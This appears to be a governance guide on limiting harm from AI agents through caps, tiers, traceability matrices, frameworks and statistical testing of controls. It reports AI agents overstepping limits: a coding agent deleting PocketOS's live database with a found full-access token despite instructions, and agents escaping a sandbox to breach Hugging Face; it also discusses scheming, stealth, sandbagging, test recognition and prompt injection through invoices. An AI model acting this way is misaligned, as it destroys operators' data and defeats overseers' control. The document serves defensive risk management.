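The cap must also hold when the agent malfunctions, so it should not depend on the agent following an instruction. IMDA advises organisations to prefer fixed limits that the system enforces. In one of its case studies, Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director authorises a maximum combined bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. Separate hardware checks each action against this authorisation and blocks anything outside it. The case study gives no figure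 for how often the hardware has blocked an action. A cap suits payroll well because the company knows roughly what the total should be.

### Sorting actions into tiers

Few companies can estimate an error rate and a loss for everything their agents do. Dayos, a business automation company that IMDA uses as a case study, scored each type of request to its IT help desk on three simpler questions. How bad would a mistake be? Can anyone undo the action? Could a person realistically review it at each step? The answers determined what its agent may do:

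| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Acts once the user who made the request confirms |
| 2. Moderate severity, partially reversible | 30% | Updates to accounting categories, failed connections between systems | Diagnoses and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
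| 3. High severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Releasing software, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

No engineer reviews the first tier in advance. A reviewer audits a sample afterwards, which Dayos considers enough because staff can correct any mistake. This lets people focus on the 30% of tickets where the agent waits for them. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, where a mistake would be hardest to repair.

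Some actions in the first tier may not be fully reversible. The company can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but it can't undo the disclosure if someone read a salary file before the next audit. Requests for personnel records therefore probably don't belong in tier 1, though requests for access to a shared calendar may. The case study shows that such a system is practical and reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence fees, but it doesn't establish how safe the system is because it gives no error rates for any tier.

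### The database deleted in one call

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which provides software to car rental businesses. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

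According to a blog post by the hosting company, Railway (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*), the agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem and decided that deleting a storage volume would help. It found an access token on the user's machine that gave full control of the account, and used it to send the deletion command to Railway's API, the interface that programs use to send instructions.

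The agent deleted the volume through Railway's API, which is designed for programs. The deletion took effect at once and made the backups appear unavailable. A person who deleted the same volume from Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. Two weeks earlier, in a thread on Railway's support forum, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee had told another customer that a deletion through the API was permanent.

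PocketOS was luckier because Railway recovered its data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway now delays deletions through the API by 48 hours as well. PocketOS could not have restored the data on its own, so the deletion still failed Waghmare and Sufi's second condition. Other companies have recovered less. In July, Antipov reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026) that an agent running on Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data.

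IMDA's discussion paper on liability cites the April deletion as a case where an agent caused harm "despite safeguards". The safeguard Chandler describes was an instruction, which the agent could fail to follow. Regardless of the agent's choices, a token without access to the live database would have prevented the deletion, and a 48-hour delay would have made it fairly harmless.

### Choosing between the controls

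A company has several ways to limit the harm from an irreversible action:

| Control | For the payments agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the tool | The agent prepares payments and a clerk sends them | The company loses much of the time the agent saved |
| Spending cap | $25,000 per transfer and $2.5 million per day | Errors below the cap still get through |
| Delay | Each transfer waits 24 hours before it goes to the bank | It achieves nothing unless someone looks for errors |
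| Staging | A clerk reviews the day's transfers together before any of them goes out | An error can hide in a long list |
| Backup | The company copies its supplier records every night | It cannot restore money or secrets |
| Approval | A clerk decides on each transfer above a set amount | Attention fades |

Removing the tool is the most reliable option and makes sense when the agent rarely needs it. Otherwise, a cap should usually come first, since it takes little effort to add and works even if all the other controls fail.

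A delay can make an irreversible action reversible for a while. Its value depends on how many errors someone finds in time. During the 24 hours, the company could use the contact details already on file to tell each supplier which account will receive the payment. If this exposed half of the wrong transfers, the expected loss would fall from $40,000 to $20,000 a month. With a clerk who catches 80% of the remaining errors, the threshold for approval would rise from $2,500 to $5,000. The company would pay some suppliers a day late, which matters little for most invoices but more for urgent ones.

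Staging lets the reviewer see a pattern they would miss in separate prompts, such as six suppliers who changed banks on the same day. The company makes about 500 transfers on a working day, so the screen should list new accounts and unusual amounts first. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its individual requests. People may look harder at a whole plan than at a single step, but they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

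A backup is useful only if whatever destroys the original cannot also destroy the backup. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian fund worth $124 billion. Copies in other regions did not prevent the loss, and the fund recovered because it had a backup with another provider, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024). No AI was involved, but the same reasoning applies to an agent, whose credentials should not allow it to delete the backups.

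Combining several of these controls seems sensible for the payments agent. The agent can draft changes to supplier records freely, since a clerk confirms new bank details and the company keeps a nightly backup. Its transfers stay under the caps and wait for 24 hours, and a clerk approves those above $5,000. These choices depend on each other. If a manager later cut the delay to an hour, the notices would expose fewer errors, and $5,000 would no longer be the right threshold for approval.

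## Linking each control to a risk and to evidence

A manager who wanted to shorten the 24-hour delay would not know that the $5,000 threshold depends on it unless someone had recorded this. A company can keep such records in a traceability matrix, a table that links each risk to its controls and each control to the evidence that it works. The example is simpler without the delay, so assume the company has not introduced it yet and a clerk approves every transfer above $2,500, the earlier threshold.

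### Stating the risks

The matrix starts from a list of risks, and each entry is more useful if it gives a cause, an event and a harm. For example, an invoice carries a fraudster's bank details, the agent pays the fraudster, and the company loses $4,000. Each part suggests a different control. The company could accept invoices only through a website where suppliers log in, check the account before paying, or insure itself against the loss. If an entry only reads "fraud" or "AI error", nobody can tell whether a particular control addresses it.

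GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, uses a similar formula in its Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework. Each risk combines an element of the system, a way it can fail and a resulting hazard (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025, *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*). The element may be a component such as a tool, a design feature such as access controls, or a capability such as making payments. It may fail because the agent performs badly, an outsider manipulates the agent, or a tool breaks.

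Working through these combinations can reveal overlooked risks, though some combinations make no sense. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that research or industry cases support. That is sensible for a list shared by many organisations, but it seems too strict for a single company, which may know of unpublished dangers in its own work.

It also helps to check the list against general types of harm. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a comparison of governance frameworks, gives the five types in IMDA's guide: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches, and disruption to connected systems. The payments manager might not have thought about unfairness, but the agent could query small suppliers' invoices more often and so pay them later.

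Suppose that she settles on five risks:

| Risk | Cause | Event | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payee | An invoice carries a fraudster's bank details | The agent pays the fraudster | The company loses $4,000 on average |
| Duplicate payment | A supplier sends the same invoice twice | The agent pays it twice | The company is $4,000 short until the supplier refunds it |
| Deleted records | The agent mistakes current suppliers for old duplicates | It deletes their records | The company cannot pay them until someone restores the records |
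| Hidden instructions | An invoice contains text written to manipulate the agent | The agent emails other suppliers' bank details to an outsider | Criminals can use the details to defraud those suppliers |
| Payment beyond authority | The agent misreads a decimal point | It tries to send $400,000 instead of $4,000 | The company loses money that nobody allowed the agent to spend |

The fourth risk names a specific event, the leak of bank details, so it is clear that no control on payments would help. If the entry only read "the agent follows hidden instructions", a check on bank accounts would seem to address the risk, because some hidden instructions ask for money. The manager could add a separate row for those instructions.

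Specific scenarios also help people design tests. *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a governance framework for AI agents, includes an example scenario with each entry in its illustrative risk register. In one, a doctor's agent and a pharmacy's agent unintentionally authorise a prescription without the required oversight. An engineer could try to reproduce that in a test system, which would be difficult if the entry were only the word "collusion".

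### Completing the matrix

For each control, the company records an owner, a test, a pass mark and the date of the latest result. The control's owner need not be the agent's owner. For instance, the payments manager is accountable for the agent as a whole, but an engineer is better placed to look after the backup. Sometimes the person who could act works elsewhere, so Reid and colleagues identify who can act on each risk they discuss and note where no existing party can.

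The company should set the pass mark before running the test. Otherwise, a team that catches 30 of 50 false invoices may decide that 30 was good enough. Finally, someone with the authority to do so accepts the remaining risk.

The company's matrix might look like this in October:

| Risk | Control and owner | Test and pass mark | Latest evidence | Residual risk and who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
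| Wrong payee | Payee match, which holds transfers to unconfirmed accounts until a clerk decides (payments manager) | Stop at least 40 of 50 planted false invoices | Stopped 40 on 3 September | $8,000 a month; finance director, 10 September |
| Wrong payee, payment beyond authority | Approval above $2,500 (payments manager) | None | A settings file shows that it is switched on | Nobody has estimated its effect |
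| Duplicate payment | Duplicate check (payments manager) | Stop at least 95 of 100 repeated invoices | Stopped 98 on 3 September | A few duplicates, which suppliers usually refund; payments manager, 10 September |
| Deleted records | Nightly backup (lead engineer) | Restore all records within four hours | Passed on 12 March; the database moved to a new system in June | Unknown; nobody has accepted it |
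| Hidden instructions | None | None | None | Unknown; nobody has accepted it |
| Payment beyond authority | Payment cap (lead engineer) | Refuse every attempt to exceed either limit | Refused all on 4 September | Misread amounts below the cap; finance director, 10 September |
| None listed | Review of email tone (communications team) | Find no more than two rude emails in a sample of 50 | Found one on 30 September | None recorded |

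The finance director accepted the figure of $8,000 a month one week after the trial that supports it. If she had signed in August, before the trial, she would have accepted a number that nobody had measured. Azarang's conditions for justifying a release include that the approval come after the evidence it relies on, and that the approval cover what the organisation actually deploys. He found no existing framework that checks whether the approval came after the evidence.

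### Reading it in both directions

Reading the matrix forwards means starting from each risk and checking whether a control addresses it and whether current evidence supports that control. Four of the five risks have a control, and the fifth, hidden instructions, has none. Current evidence supports the controls for three of those four risks. The backup may well work, but the March test used a database the company no longer uses.

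Reporting this to the board as "80% of risks controlled" would be a mistake, because the percentage gives a duplicate payment, which a supplier will probably refund, the same weight as a leak of bank details that nobody can undo. A list of the gaps would be more informative.

Some of ARC's controls could fill the gap. One uses a separate language model to extract only the required fields from an input. The payments agent would then receive the supplier's name, the invoice number, the amount and the account, but not the free text where an attacker would hide instructions. Another control uses software to detect such instructions, but Khoo and colleagues warn that detectors trained on past attacks may miss new ones. The company could also prevent the agent from emailing any address not already on file, which would work even if the agent tried to follow the hidden instructions.

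Reading the matrix backwards means starting from each control and asking why the company has it. The review of email tone doesn't address any listed risk, but the company shouldn't necessarily drop it, because the matrix may be missing a risk. Perhaps a supplier once threatened to leave after a rude email, and nobody recorded the reason for the review. If so, the manager can add a row for it. If nobody remembers a reason, the reviewers could look for leaked bank details instead, although they could prevent a leak only by reading the emails before the agent sends them.

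Reading backwards can also show that the reason for a control has changed. The company chose to require approval above $2,500 on the assumption that one transfer in a thousand is wrong. If the payee match stops eight in ten of those, only one transfer in 5,000 is still wrong when it reaches the clerk for approval. By the same formula as before, with an approval that costs $2 and a clerk who catches 80% of errors, approval would be worth its cost only above $12,500. The manager might still keep the lower threshold in case the payee match fails, but she should know that this is now the reason for it.

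### Origins and evidence of benefit

Engineers developed these methods for systems that can kill people if they fail. The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, requires programmes to keep a hazard tracking system. For each hazard, the system records the measures the programme chose, the verification that they reduced the risk, and the acceptance of the remaining risk. Someone more senior must accept more serious risks, much as the finance director accepts $8,000 a month in wrong payments while the payments manager can accept a few duplicates.

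Aircraft makers link software requirements to code and tests, and link the code back to the requirements, under DO-178C, the guidance that aviation regulators accept for airborne software. Code that traces back to no requirement may do something in flight that nobody asked for, so the developers have to remove it or explain it. The review of email tone is a much less dangerous example of the same problem.

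Some evidence suggests that tracing helps software developers. In *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability when evolving and maintaining a software system?* (2015), Mäder and Egyed gave 71 participants real maintenance tasks from two existing projects. The participants had links between requirements and code for half of the tasks. With the links, they worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. Rempel and Mäder (2017), in *Preventing Defects*, compared 24 open-source projects and found fewer defects where the links were more complete.

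Both results are encouraging, but neither study looked at links between risks and controls. Participants in the experiment sketched their solutions on paper, so the study did not test whether working software improved. In the comparison of projects, careful teams may simply have kept better links and written better code.

There appears to be no similar study of AI agents. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet evaluated ARC empirically. A matrix would probably help a company notice a missing control, because an empty cell is hard to overlook, but it is still unknown whether companies that keep a matrix suffer fewer losses.

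### How the main frameworks make the links

Several published frameworks list risks or controls that a company could use as a starting point. They differ in whether they link controls to risks, to evidence, or only to the clauses of another framework.

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The organisation assesses its risks, chooses the controls it needs, and checks them against the standard's reference list for omissions. It then writes a Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding controls. Management must approve the plan for treating the risks and accept the risks that remain.

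The Statement therefore links controls to risks, as long as the reasons refer to particular risks. An auditor would learn very little from a reason such as "good practice". The Statement must also explain why controls were excluded, which is useful because a simple matrix shows only that a control is absent, not whether anyone considered it. The Statement doesn't have to show that each control works, which the standard covers separately through monitoring and internal audits.

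Under **NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework**, organisations should document their risk controls, regularly assess how effective they are, and record the risks that remain. The framework covers every part of the matrix in general terms but does not supply specific controls. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, describes it as a risk framework, not a control catalogue.

NIST also publishes a "crosswalk", a table that pairs parts of its framework with clauses of ISO/IEC 42001. For example, it pairs the item on transparent risk management policies with the ISO clauses on assessing and treating AI risks. The table can save a company from writing the same policy twice, but it does not help anyone judge whether the payee match works.

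**The EU AI Act.** The Act sorts AI systems into tiers by risk, and a tier alone gives a company nothing specific to link a control to. For high-risk systems, however, the Act requires providers to do work that resembles a matrix:

- *Article 9* requires them to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to adopt measures against them. They must test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, must be acceptable.
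- *Article 11* requires technical documentation before the system goes on the market. It must describe the risk management system and include test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. Providers must keep it up to date.
- *Article 17* requires a quality management system, which includes procedures for testing and a framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and staff.

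These articles link measures to risks and require evidence about the system, but they do not explicitly require a separate test result for every measure. According to Standard Intelligence, a compliance vendor, the Act specifies what organisations must document, but not how. A provider could meet the duty with a matrix or another format.

An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The payments agent falls into neither group, so the company's matrix is voluntary.

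**GovTech Singapore's ARC framework** makes the most direct link between risks and controls. Its draft register lists 46 risks and 88 controls, with recommended controls for each risk. It ranks the controls in three levels: fundamental requirements, standard controls that organisations should adopt or adapt, and best practice for high-risk systems. The project's website, *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, separates risks common to all agents from those that come with a particular capability, so a company can skip the risks of capabilities its agent lacks.

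The register also cites a real example or academic study for each risk, as evidence that the danger exists. It has no column for evidence that a control works, so a company would have to add the test, the pass mark and the result.

ARC's method for choosing among risks can leave out severe but unlikely ones. A company scores each risk from one to five for impact and for likelihood, and sets a minimum for both. In one worked example, a research agent faces 38 possible risks. With minimums of three for impact and four for likelihood, a more manageable ten remain, and the register links 17 controls to them. But if the company used these minimums for the payments agent, it could ignore the chance of a hijacked agent sending $40 million to a fraudster, because the likelihood would probably score only one. It would be safer to keep every risk with the highest impact score, however unlikely it seems.

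**AIUC-1** is a standard for certifying AI agents. According to LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, the January 2026 version had 49 controls under six broad risks: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and harm to society. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* gives an example of a data and privacy control, which lets an agent access only information relevant to its task.

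These groups are much broader than the risks in the company's matrix. "Reliability" could cover both wrong payees and duplicate payments, so a company could have several reliability controls but none that address duplicate payments. AIUC-1 does more to link controls to evidence. *AIUC-1*, a wiki page about the standard, reports that an update in early 2026 labelled evidence as legal, technical, operational or third-party. These labels could help a company notice that all its evidence for a control consists of policies.

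Version 1.1 of the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix contains 247 control objectives in 18 areas. The Alliance classifies each objective by type, owner, part of the system, lifecycle stage and threat category. The threat category links a control to a kind of risk, but not to a particular event and harm. The package also includes 320 assessment questions and guidance for auditors on verifying controls. These explain how to look for evidence, but the company still has to collect it.

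The Alliance has also mapped its matrix to five other frameworks. According to Bregkou, who works there, ISO/IEC 42001 fully covers 59% of the 247 objectives, AIUC-1 28%, the EU AI Act 20%, and NIST's framework and its generative AI profile 7%. These percentages measure how much of the Alliance's matrix each framework covers, so the Act's 20% does not mean that a company with all 247 controls would be only 20% compliant with the Act. A low percentage also does not necessarily mean that a framework is weak. Of the 104 objectives that AIUC-1 does not cover at all, it deliberately leaves 97 to other security standards.

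| Framework | Links controls to risks? | Links controls to evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes, if the stated reasons refer to risks | Not in the Statement of Applicability |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | In general terms | In general terms |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems | Mostly for the system as a whole |
| ARC | Yes, risk by risk | No |
| AIUC-1 | To six broad risks | Yes, by type of evidence |
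| AI Controls Matrix | To categories of threat | Through guidance for auditors |
| Crosswalks between frameworks | No, only to another framework's clauses | No |

A company could take many of its risks from ARC and its ideas for verifying controls from the Alliance, but it would still have to fill in the matrix itself. Experts seem to think more work is needed. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields, ranked a risk management framework for agents fourth among AI security priorities for cost-effectiveness, though only tenth for importance. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that could profit from such a framework.

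### Copied lists

A company that filled its matrix by copying ARC's register would list 46 risks, including unauthorised transactions and the deletion of data. It would have no entry for paying the same invoice twice, because that risk is specific to paying invoices and the register covers agents in general. It would also have controls for generating images and running code, which the payments agent doesn't do. Khoo and colleagues intend the register as a starting point and tell organisations to adapt it to their own circumstances.

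Crosswalks make a different kind of copying possible. The company might map its payee match to one of the Alliance's objectives, which maps to an ISO clause, which maps to an item in NIST's framework, and then claim that the payee match satisfies NIST's item. But each link may be only partial, so after three steps the control and the item may have little in common. The Alliance's own mapping lists partial gaps between 39% of its objectives and ISO/IEC 42001.

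Even an accurate crosswalk only compares documents. According to NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, NIST staff review submissions against several conditions, including that the mapping accurately reflects NIST's framework. They don't test any controls. A crosswalk can still show where links are missing. The Secure Controls Framework is a catalogue of security controls, and its *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) records "no relationship" where a clause of ISO/IEC 42001 has no matching control.

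### One control for many risks

It is easy to propose human approval as a control for almost any risk. ARC's draft register lists human approval before high-impact actions five times, and has separate entries for similar controls on sensitive communications, business transactions and destructive changes to data. Khoo and colleagues recognise that some controls overlap, and one control can reasonably address several risks. But many rows depend on the same few people paying attention, so the matrix may appear to contain more separate safeguards than it does.

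The company's matrix lists approval as a control against both wrong payees and payments beyond authority. The payee match also depends on a clerk, who decides what to do with each transfer the software holds. If the same clerk also approves large transfers, the two controls are less independent than they look.

Two controls can let through far fewer wrong transfers if they fail independently than if they fail together. Assume that every transfer needs approval, and that the payee match and the approval each stop 80% of wrong transfers. If they fail independently, they let through 20% of 20%, or 4%. With ten wrong transfers a month, that is an average of 0.4, worth $1,600. If the clerk makes the same mistake both times, the second control adds nothing and the company still loses $8,000 a month. The company could reduce this problem by having different people make the two decisions and by showing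 the second person the invoice without the first person's verdict.

The manager can find such dependencies by counting how many risks in the matrix rely on each control or person. It makes sense to test the controls with the highest counts first. Approval is the only one of the company's six controls that it credits against two risks, but it is also the only one that nobody has tested.

### Links that nobody updates

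A matrix that is correct when the company writes it can be wrong a few months later. The backup is an example of what Azarang calls a break in evidence continuity, which happens when someone reuses an evaluation after a change that the evaluation did not cover. The cell contains a real test, a pass and a date, so a reader would notice the problem only if they knew that the database moved in June.

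ARC's own paper shows how easily these links become outdated. In its research agent example, the summary lists ten risks that need controls, including numbers 53 and 54, but the register ends at 46. The summary also includes risk 9, which the detailed assessment rates as not relevant, and omits risk 7, which it rates as relevant. Presumably somebody renumbered the register without updating the summary. A developer who followed the summary would add controls against the wrong risk and could leave out a defence against malicious input.

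This is only a draft with an invented example, but safety-critical projects have similar problems. *Mind the Gap* (Rempel, Mäder and colleagues, 2014) checked the traceability records of seven safety-critical software systems against the guidelines that applied to each. None fully conformed. Its method looks for problems such as missing links and redundant or inconsistent data.

Links can also point to evidence that is missing or cannot be checked. Azarang examined 15 public software projects that had adopted tools for proving how they built each release. Seven published only source code, so outsiders had no built product to check the proof against. Of the seven projects he could measure, five delivered what their settings specified. The sample is small and the paper is a preprint by an independent researcher, but it suggests that missing evidence may be more common than false evidence.

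Updating everything after every change would take a lot of work, and most changes affect only a few rows. A practical solution is to record, beside each piece of evidence, what would make it out of date. For the backup, that would be a change of database, and for the duplicate check, it might be a new invoice format. Whoever approves a change can then search the matrix for it and see which tests to repeat. IMDA added recommendations on change management to its guide in 2026, because small changes can have outsized effects as systems become more complex.

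This is harder for changes to the agent itself. An agent's behaviour depends on its whole configuration, including the model version, instructions, tools, data sources and settings. A supplier might update the model without any change appearing in the company's code. The matrix should therefore identify the configuration each test used, but the company's software may not record it automatically.

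Azarang studied the documentation of 47 platforms for delivering software or running AI models. He found none that recorded a fingerprint of the full configuration by default. A fingerprint is a code computed from the configuration's contents, and it changes whenever they do. Of the 27 platforms for models and agents, 16 recorded a version number, which is useful, but such labels can be wrong. In one system he describes, the release name was wrong for twelve releases in a row, although the fingerprints in the same file were correct. Until platforms record the full configuration themselves, the company's engineers would have to compute a fingerprint before each test and enter it beside the result.

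## Judging whether the evidence supports a control

A fingerprint beside a test result shows which configuration the company tested, but someone still has to judge whether the test was good enough. The finance director accepted a loss of $8,000 a month because the payee match had stopped 40 of 50 planted false invoices. She should know how strong a conclusion a trial of 50 invoices can support.

### Design, existence and operation

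A control can be badly designed, missing from the live system, or unreliable in daily use. Each possibility calls for different evidence. For the payee match, the company would ask:

- *Design:* Would the match stop a false invoice if it worked exactly as the engineers specified? If it compared only suppliers' names it would not, because a fraudster can copy a name. An engineer can find this flaw by reading the specification.
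- *Existence:* Is the match switched on for the live agent? A settings file can answer this for a particular day.
- *Operation:* Do the software and the clerk who decides on held transfers keep stopping false invoices, month after month? Only results from real use, or from trials that resemble it, can show this.

People can easily mistake evidence on one of these questions for evidence on another. The settings file for the company's approval rule shows only that the rule exists. PocketOS's instruction against destructive commands also existed, but its design was weak.

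### Grades of evidence

Azarang notes that auditing standards treat inquiry, which means asking people, as a weak form of evidence. Auditors should combine it with inspecting records or repeating the work themselves. For the payee match, a rough ranking from weakest to strongest might be:

| Evidence | Example | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Statement by staff | The payments manager says that clerks check every held transfer | She believes that they do |
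| Document | A written procedure for held transfers | The company designed a check |
| Settings and records | A file shows that the match is on, and a log lists the transfers it held | The check exists and has run |
| Replay of a past case | Engineers run last year's forged invoice through the match | It would stop a fraud they already know about |
| Trial by the control's owner | The payments manager plants 50 false invoices | An estimate of the share it stops |
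| Repeated independent trials | Another team plants new invoices every quarter without warning the clerks | An estimate that covers changes over time and does not depend on the owner |

The order has exceptions. A large trial by the owner may be stronger evidence than a tiny independent one, and reading the specification can reveal a flaw that every trial missed.

OpenAI has published an example of both a replay and a detection in real use. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company replayed the recorded activity from July's Hugging Face attack through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI already knew about that attack when it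 ran the test. In September, the system detected a new incident, in which a model had reached the live internet through a network fault. The system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

The September detection is better evidence, because nobody had chosen the case in advance. It still doesn't give a detection rate, since nobody knows how many similar cases the system missed. Both results also come from OpenAI itself.

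A more general way to grade evidence is to ask how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues used this approach in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) to review Google DeepMind's published argument that one of its models could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend).

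The settings file is poor evidence by this standard because it would look the same whether the payee match stopped 80% of false invoices or 20%. The trial is better evidence, but its strength depends on which rates are being compared. Stopping 40 of 50 is about 15,000 times as likely if the true rate is 80% as it is if the true rate is 50%, but less than four times as likely as it is if the true rate is 70%. The trial therefore all but rules out a match that stops only half of false invoices, but it barely distinguishes one that stops 80% from one that stops 70%.

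Barrett and colleagues used five verbal grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They did not publish numbers like these because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. DeepMind's tests of stealth (the ability to evade oversight) gave moderate confirmation that the model was not as stealthy as the best humans on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak confirmation of the broader claim that it would lack that ability in real deployment.

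### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the company wants to claim that fewer than one transfer in 1,000 goes to the wrong account. It runs n representative invoices through the agent and its controls, and every payment is correct. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n correct payments in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

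(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the company would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The same calculation, applied to two years without a disaster, gave the earlier figure of nearly 12% a month.

With 10,000 transfers a month and an average of $4,000 each, the rule gives:

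| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong transfers a month at that rate | Monthly loss at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 600 | $2.4 million |
| 300 | 1% | 100 | $400,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | $40,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | $4,000 |

The claim therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. After 300, the company could not rule out 100 wrong transfers a month. An agent that misdirected one payment in 1,000 on average would pass all 300 trials 74% of the time.

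The agent is likely to pass only if its true error rate is well below the claimed rate. In the example, one transfer in 5,000 is still wrong after the payee match. At that rate, a run of 3,000 trials would have no errors only about 55% of the time. If one transfer went wrong, the company would need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim. If it fixed the agent after the failure, it couldn't count the earlier successes, because they came from a different configuration.

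Real use produces trials quickly, about 3,000 in nine days. However, a payment counts as a success only if someone has confirmed that it reached the right account, and a supplier who wasn't paid may take weeks to complain. Before the agent goes live, the company could have it prepare payments while clerks continue to make them, and compare the two.

Planting false invoices is a more efficient way to test a single control. Only about ten real invoices a month would mislead the agent, so it would take five months to collect 50. Even 50 invoices give only a rough estimate. If the match stops 40 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the share it stops runs from about 66% to 90%. The remaining loss could then be from $4,000 to $13,500 a month, although the finance director signed for $8,000 as if it were exact. If the company planted 250 invoices and the match stopped 200, the range would narrow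 to about $6,000 to $10,000.

A pass mark has the same uncertainty. A match that stops 70% of false invoices has an 8% chance of stopping at least 40 of 50 in a trial. If the team repeated the trial until the match passed, up to five attempts in all, this inferior match would pass about a third of the time. The company should therefore record the failed trials as well as the one that passed.

### When two controls fail together

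Suppose the payee match improves until it misses only 10% of false invoices, and the company adds a second AI model that inspects each invoice for signs of forgery. In separate trials, this model also misses 10%. It is tempting to multiply the two figures and conclude that only 1% get past both. The correct calculation is:

Share missed by both = share the match misses × share of those that the second model also misses

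The match and the second model together miss 1% only if their failures are independent, meaning that the second model does as well on the invoices that got past the match as on any others. A skilled forgery is probably hard for both to detect. If the second model misses half of the invoices that got past the match, the two together miss 5%.

The company can check this by running both controls on the same planted invoices, but it needs a lot of them. With 50 invoices, the match would miss about five, so only those five would test whether the second model catches what the match misses. Even if the second model caught all five, its true miss rate on such invoices could be as high as 45%. The 3/n rule is too rough for such a small sample, so this figure uses the exact formula. To show that the rate is below 10%, the company would need the second model to catch 29 out of 29, which means planting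 about 290 invoices.

Trials can also depend on each other. An engineer might generate 3,000 test invoices from 30 templates. If the agent treats every invoice from a template alike, the company has effectively run only 30 trials, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%. Barrett and colleagues had a similar concern about DeepMind's tests of stealth, which were less independent than one would expect from their number.

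### Tests that differ from real use

All these calculations assume that the trials resemble the agent's real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in ways the existing tests had not captured when staff began using it. OpenAI paused access to the model, then built new tests from those failures. It advises that tests should reflect the kinds of task in real use and how long they run, and reports that improving the model's results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use.

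Even a trial with thousands of cases can miss serious errors if it leaves out a small class of inputs. Suppose that 5% of the company's invoices are scans of paper documents, but all 3,000 test invoices were typed. If the agent misreads the account number on one scan in 50, it will send ten payments a month to the wrong account, and the trial could not have revealed the problem. The trial supports a bound of 0.1% for typed invoices but none for scans, and a fraudster who learned this would start sending scans.

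The agent may also behave differently because it recognises a test. A model is "sandbagging" when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could, for example to hide a dangerous ability. A model might also be more careful than usual when it detects a test, which is the greater worry for the payments agent. Suppose it recognised 90% of the 3,000 test invoices as tests, perhaps because the supplier was called "Test Company Ltd". The company could then rely only on the other 300. If those were otherwise typical, the bound would go back to 1%, or 100 wrong transfers a month.

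Barrett and colleagues complain that DeepMind offered no proof that its model had not sandbagged. Such proof may be hard to obtain, but a developer can at least measure how often a model appears to recognise a test. OpenAI recommends measuring this and stopping work when the rate exceeds a set limit, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express.

For the payments agent, it would help to make the planted invoices look like real ones and mix them into an ordinary day's work, with the bank ready to stop any payment that gets through. This also keeps the clerk from recognising the test, which matters just as much when a control relies on her attention.

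### Evidence about the agent in use

Even a perfect trial supports a claim only about the configuration the company tested. After a model update, the old results may still hold, but the company can only guess that they do.

The September test of the payment cap is still useful after such a change because the cap runs in separate software, but the agent's own error rate has to be measured again. A company that enforces its most important limits outside the model therefore has less to retest.

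Azarang turns this into a test of whether the evidence justified a release. He sets four conditions, all of which must hold:

| Condition | What it requires | How the payments agent could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact continuity | The software package that the company evaluated is the one it deployed | An engineer rebuilds the package after the trial |
| Behavioural continuity | The whole configuration is also the same | The package is identical, but the model behind it is newer |
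| Evidence continuity | The results came from this configuration and not an earlier one | The team reuses June's results for October's agent |
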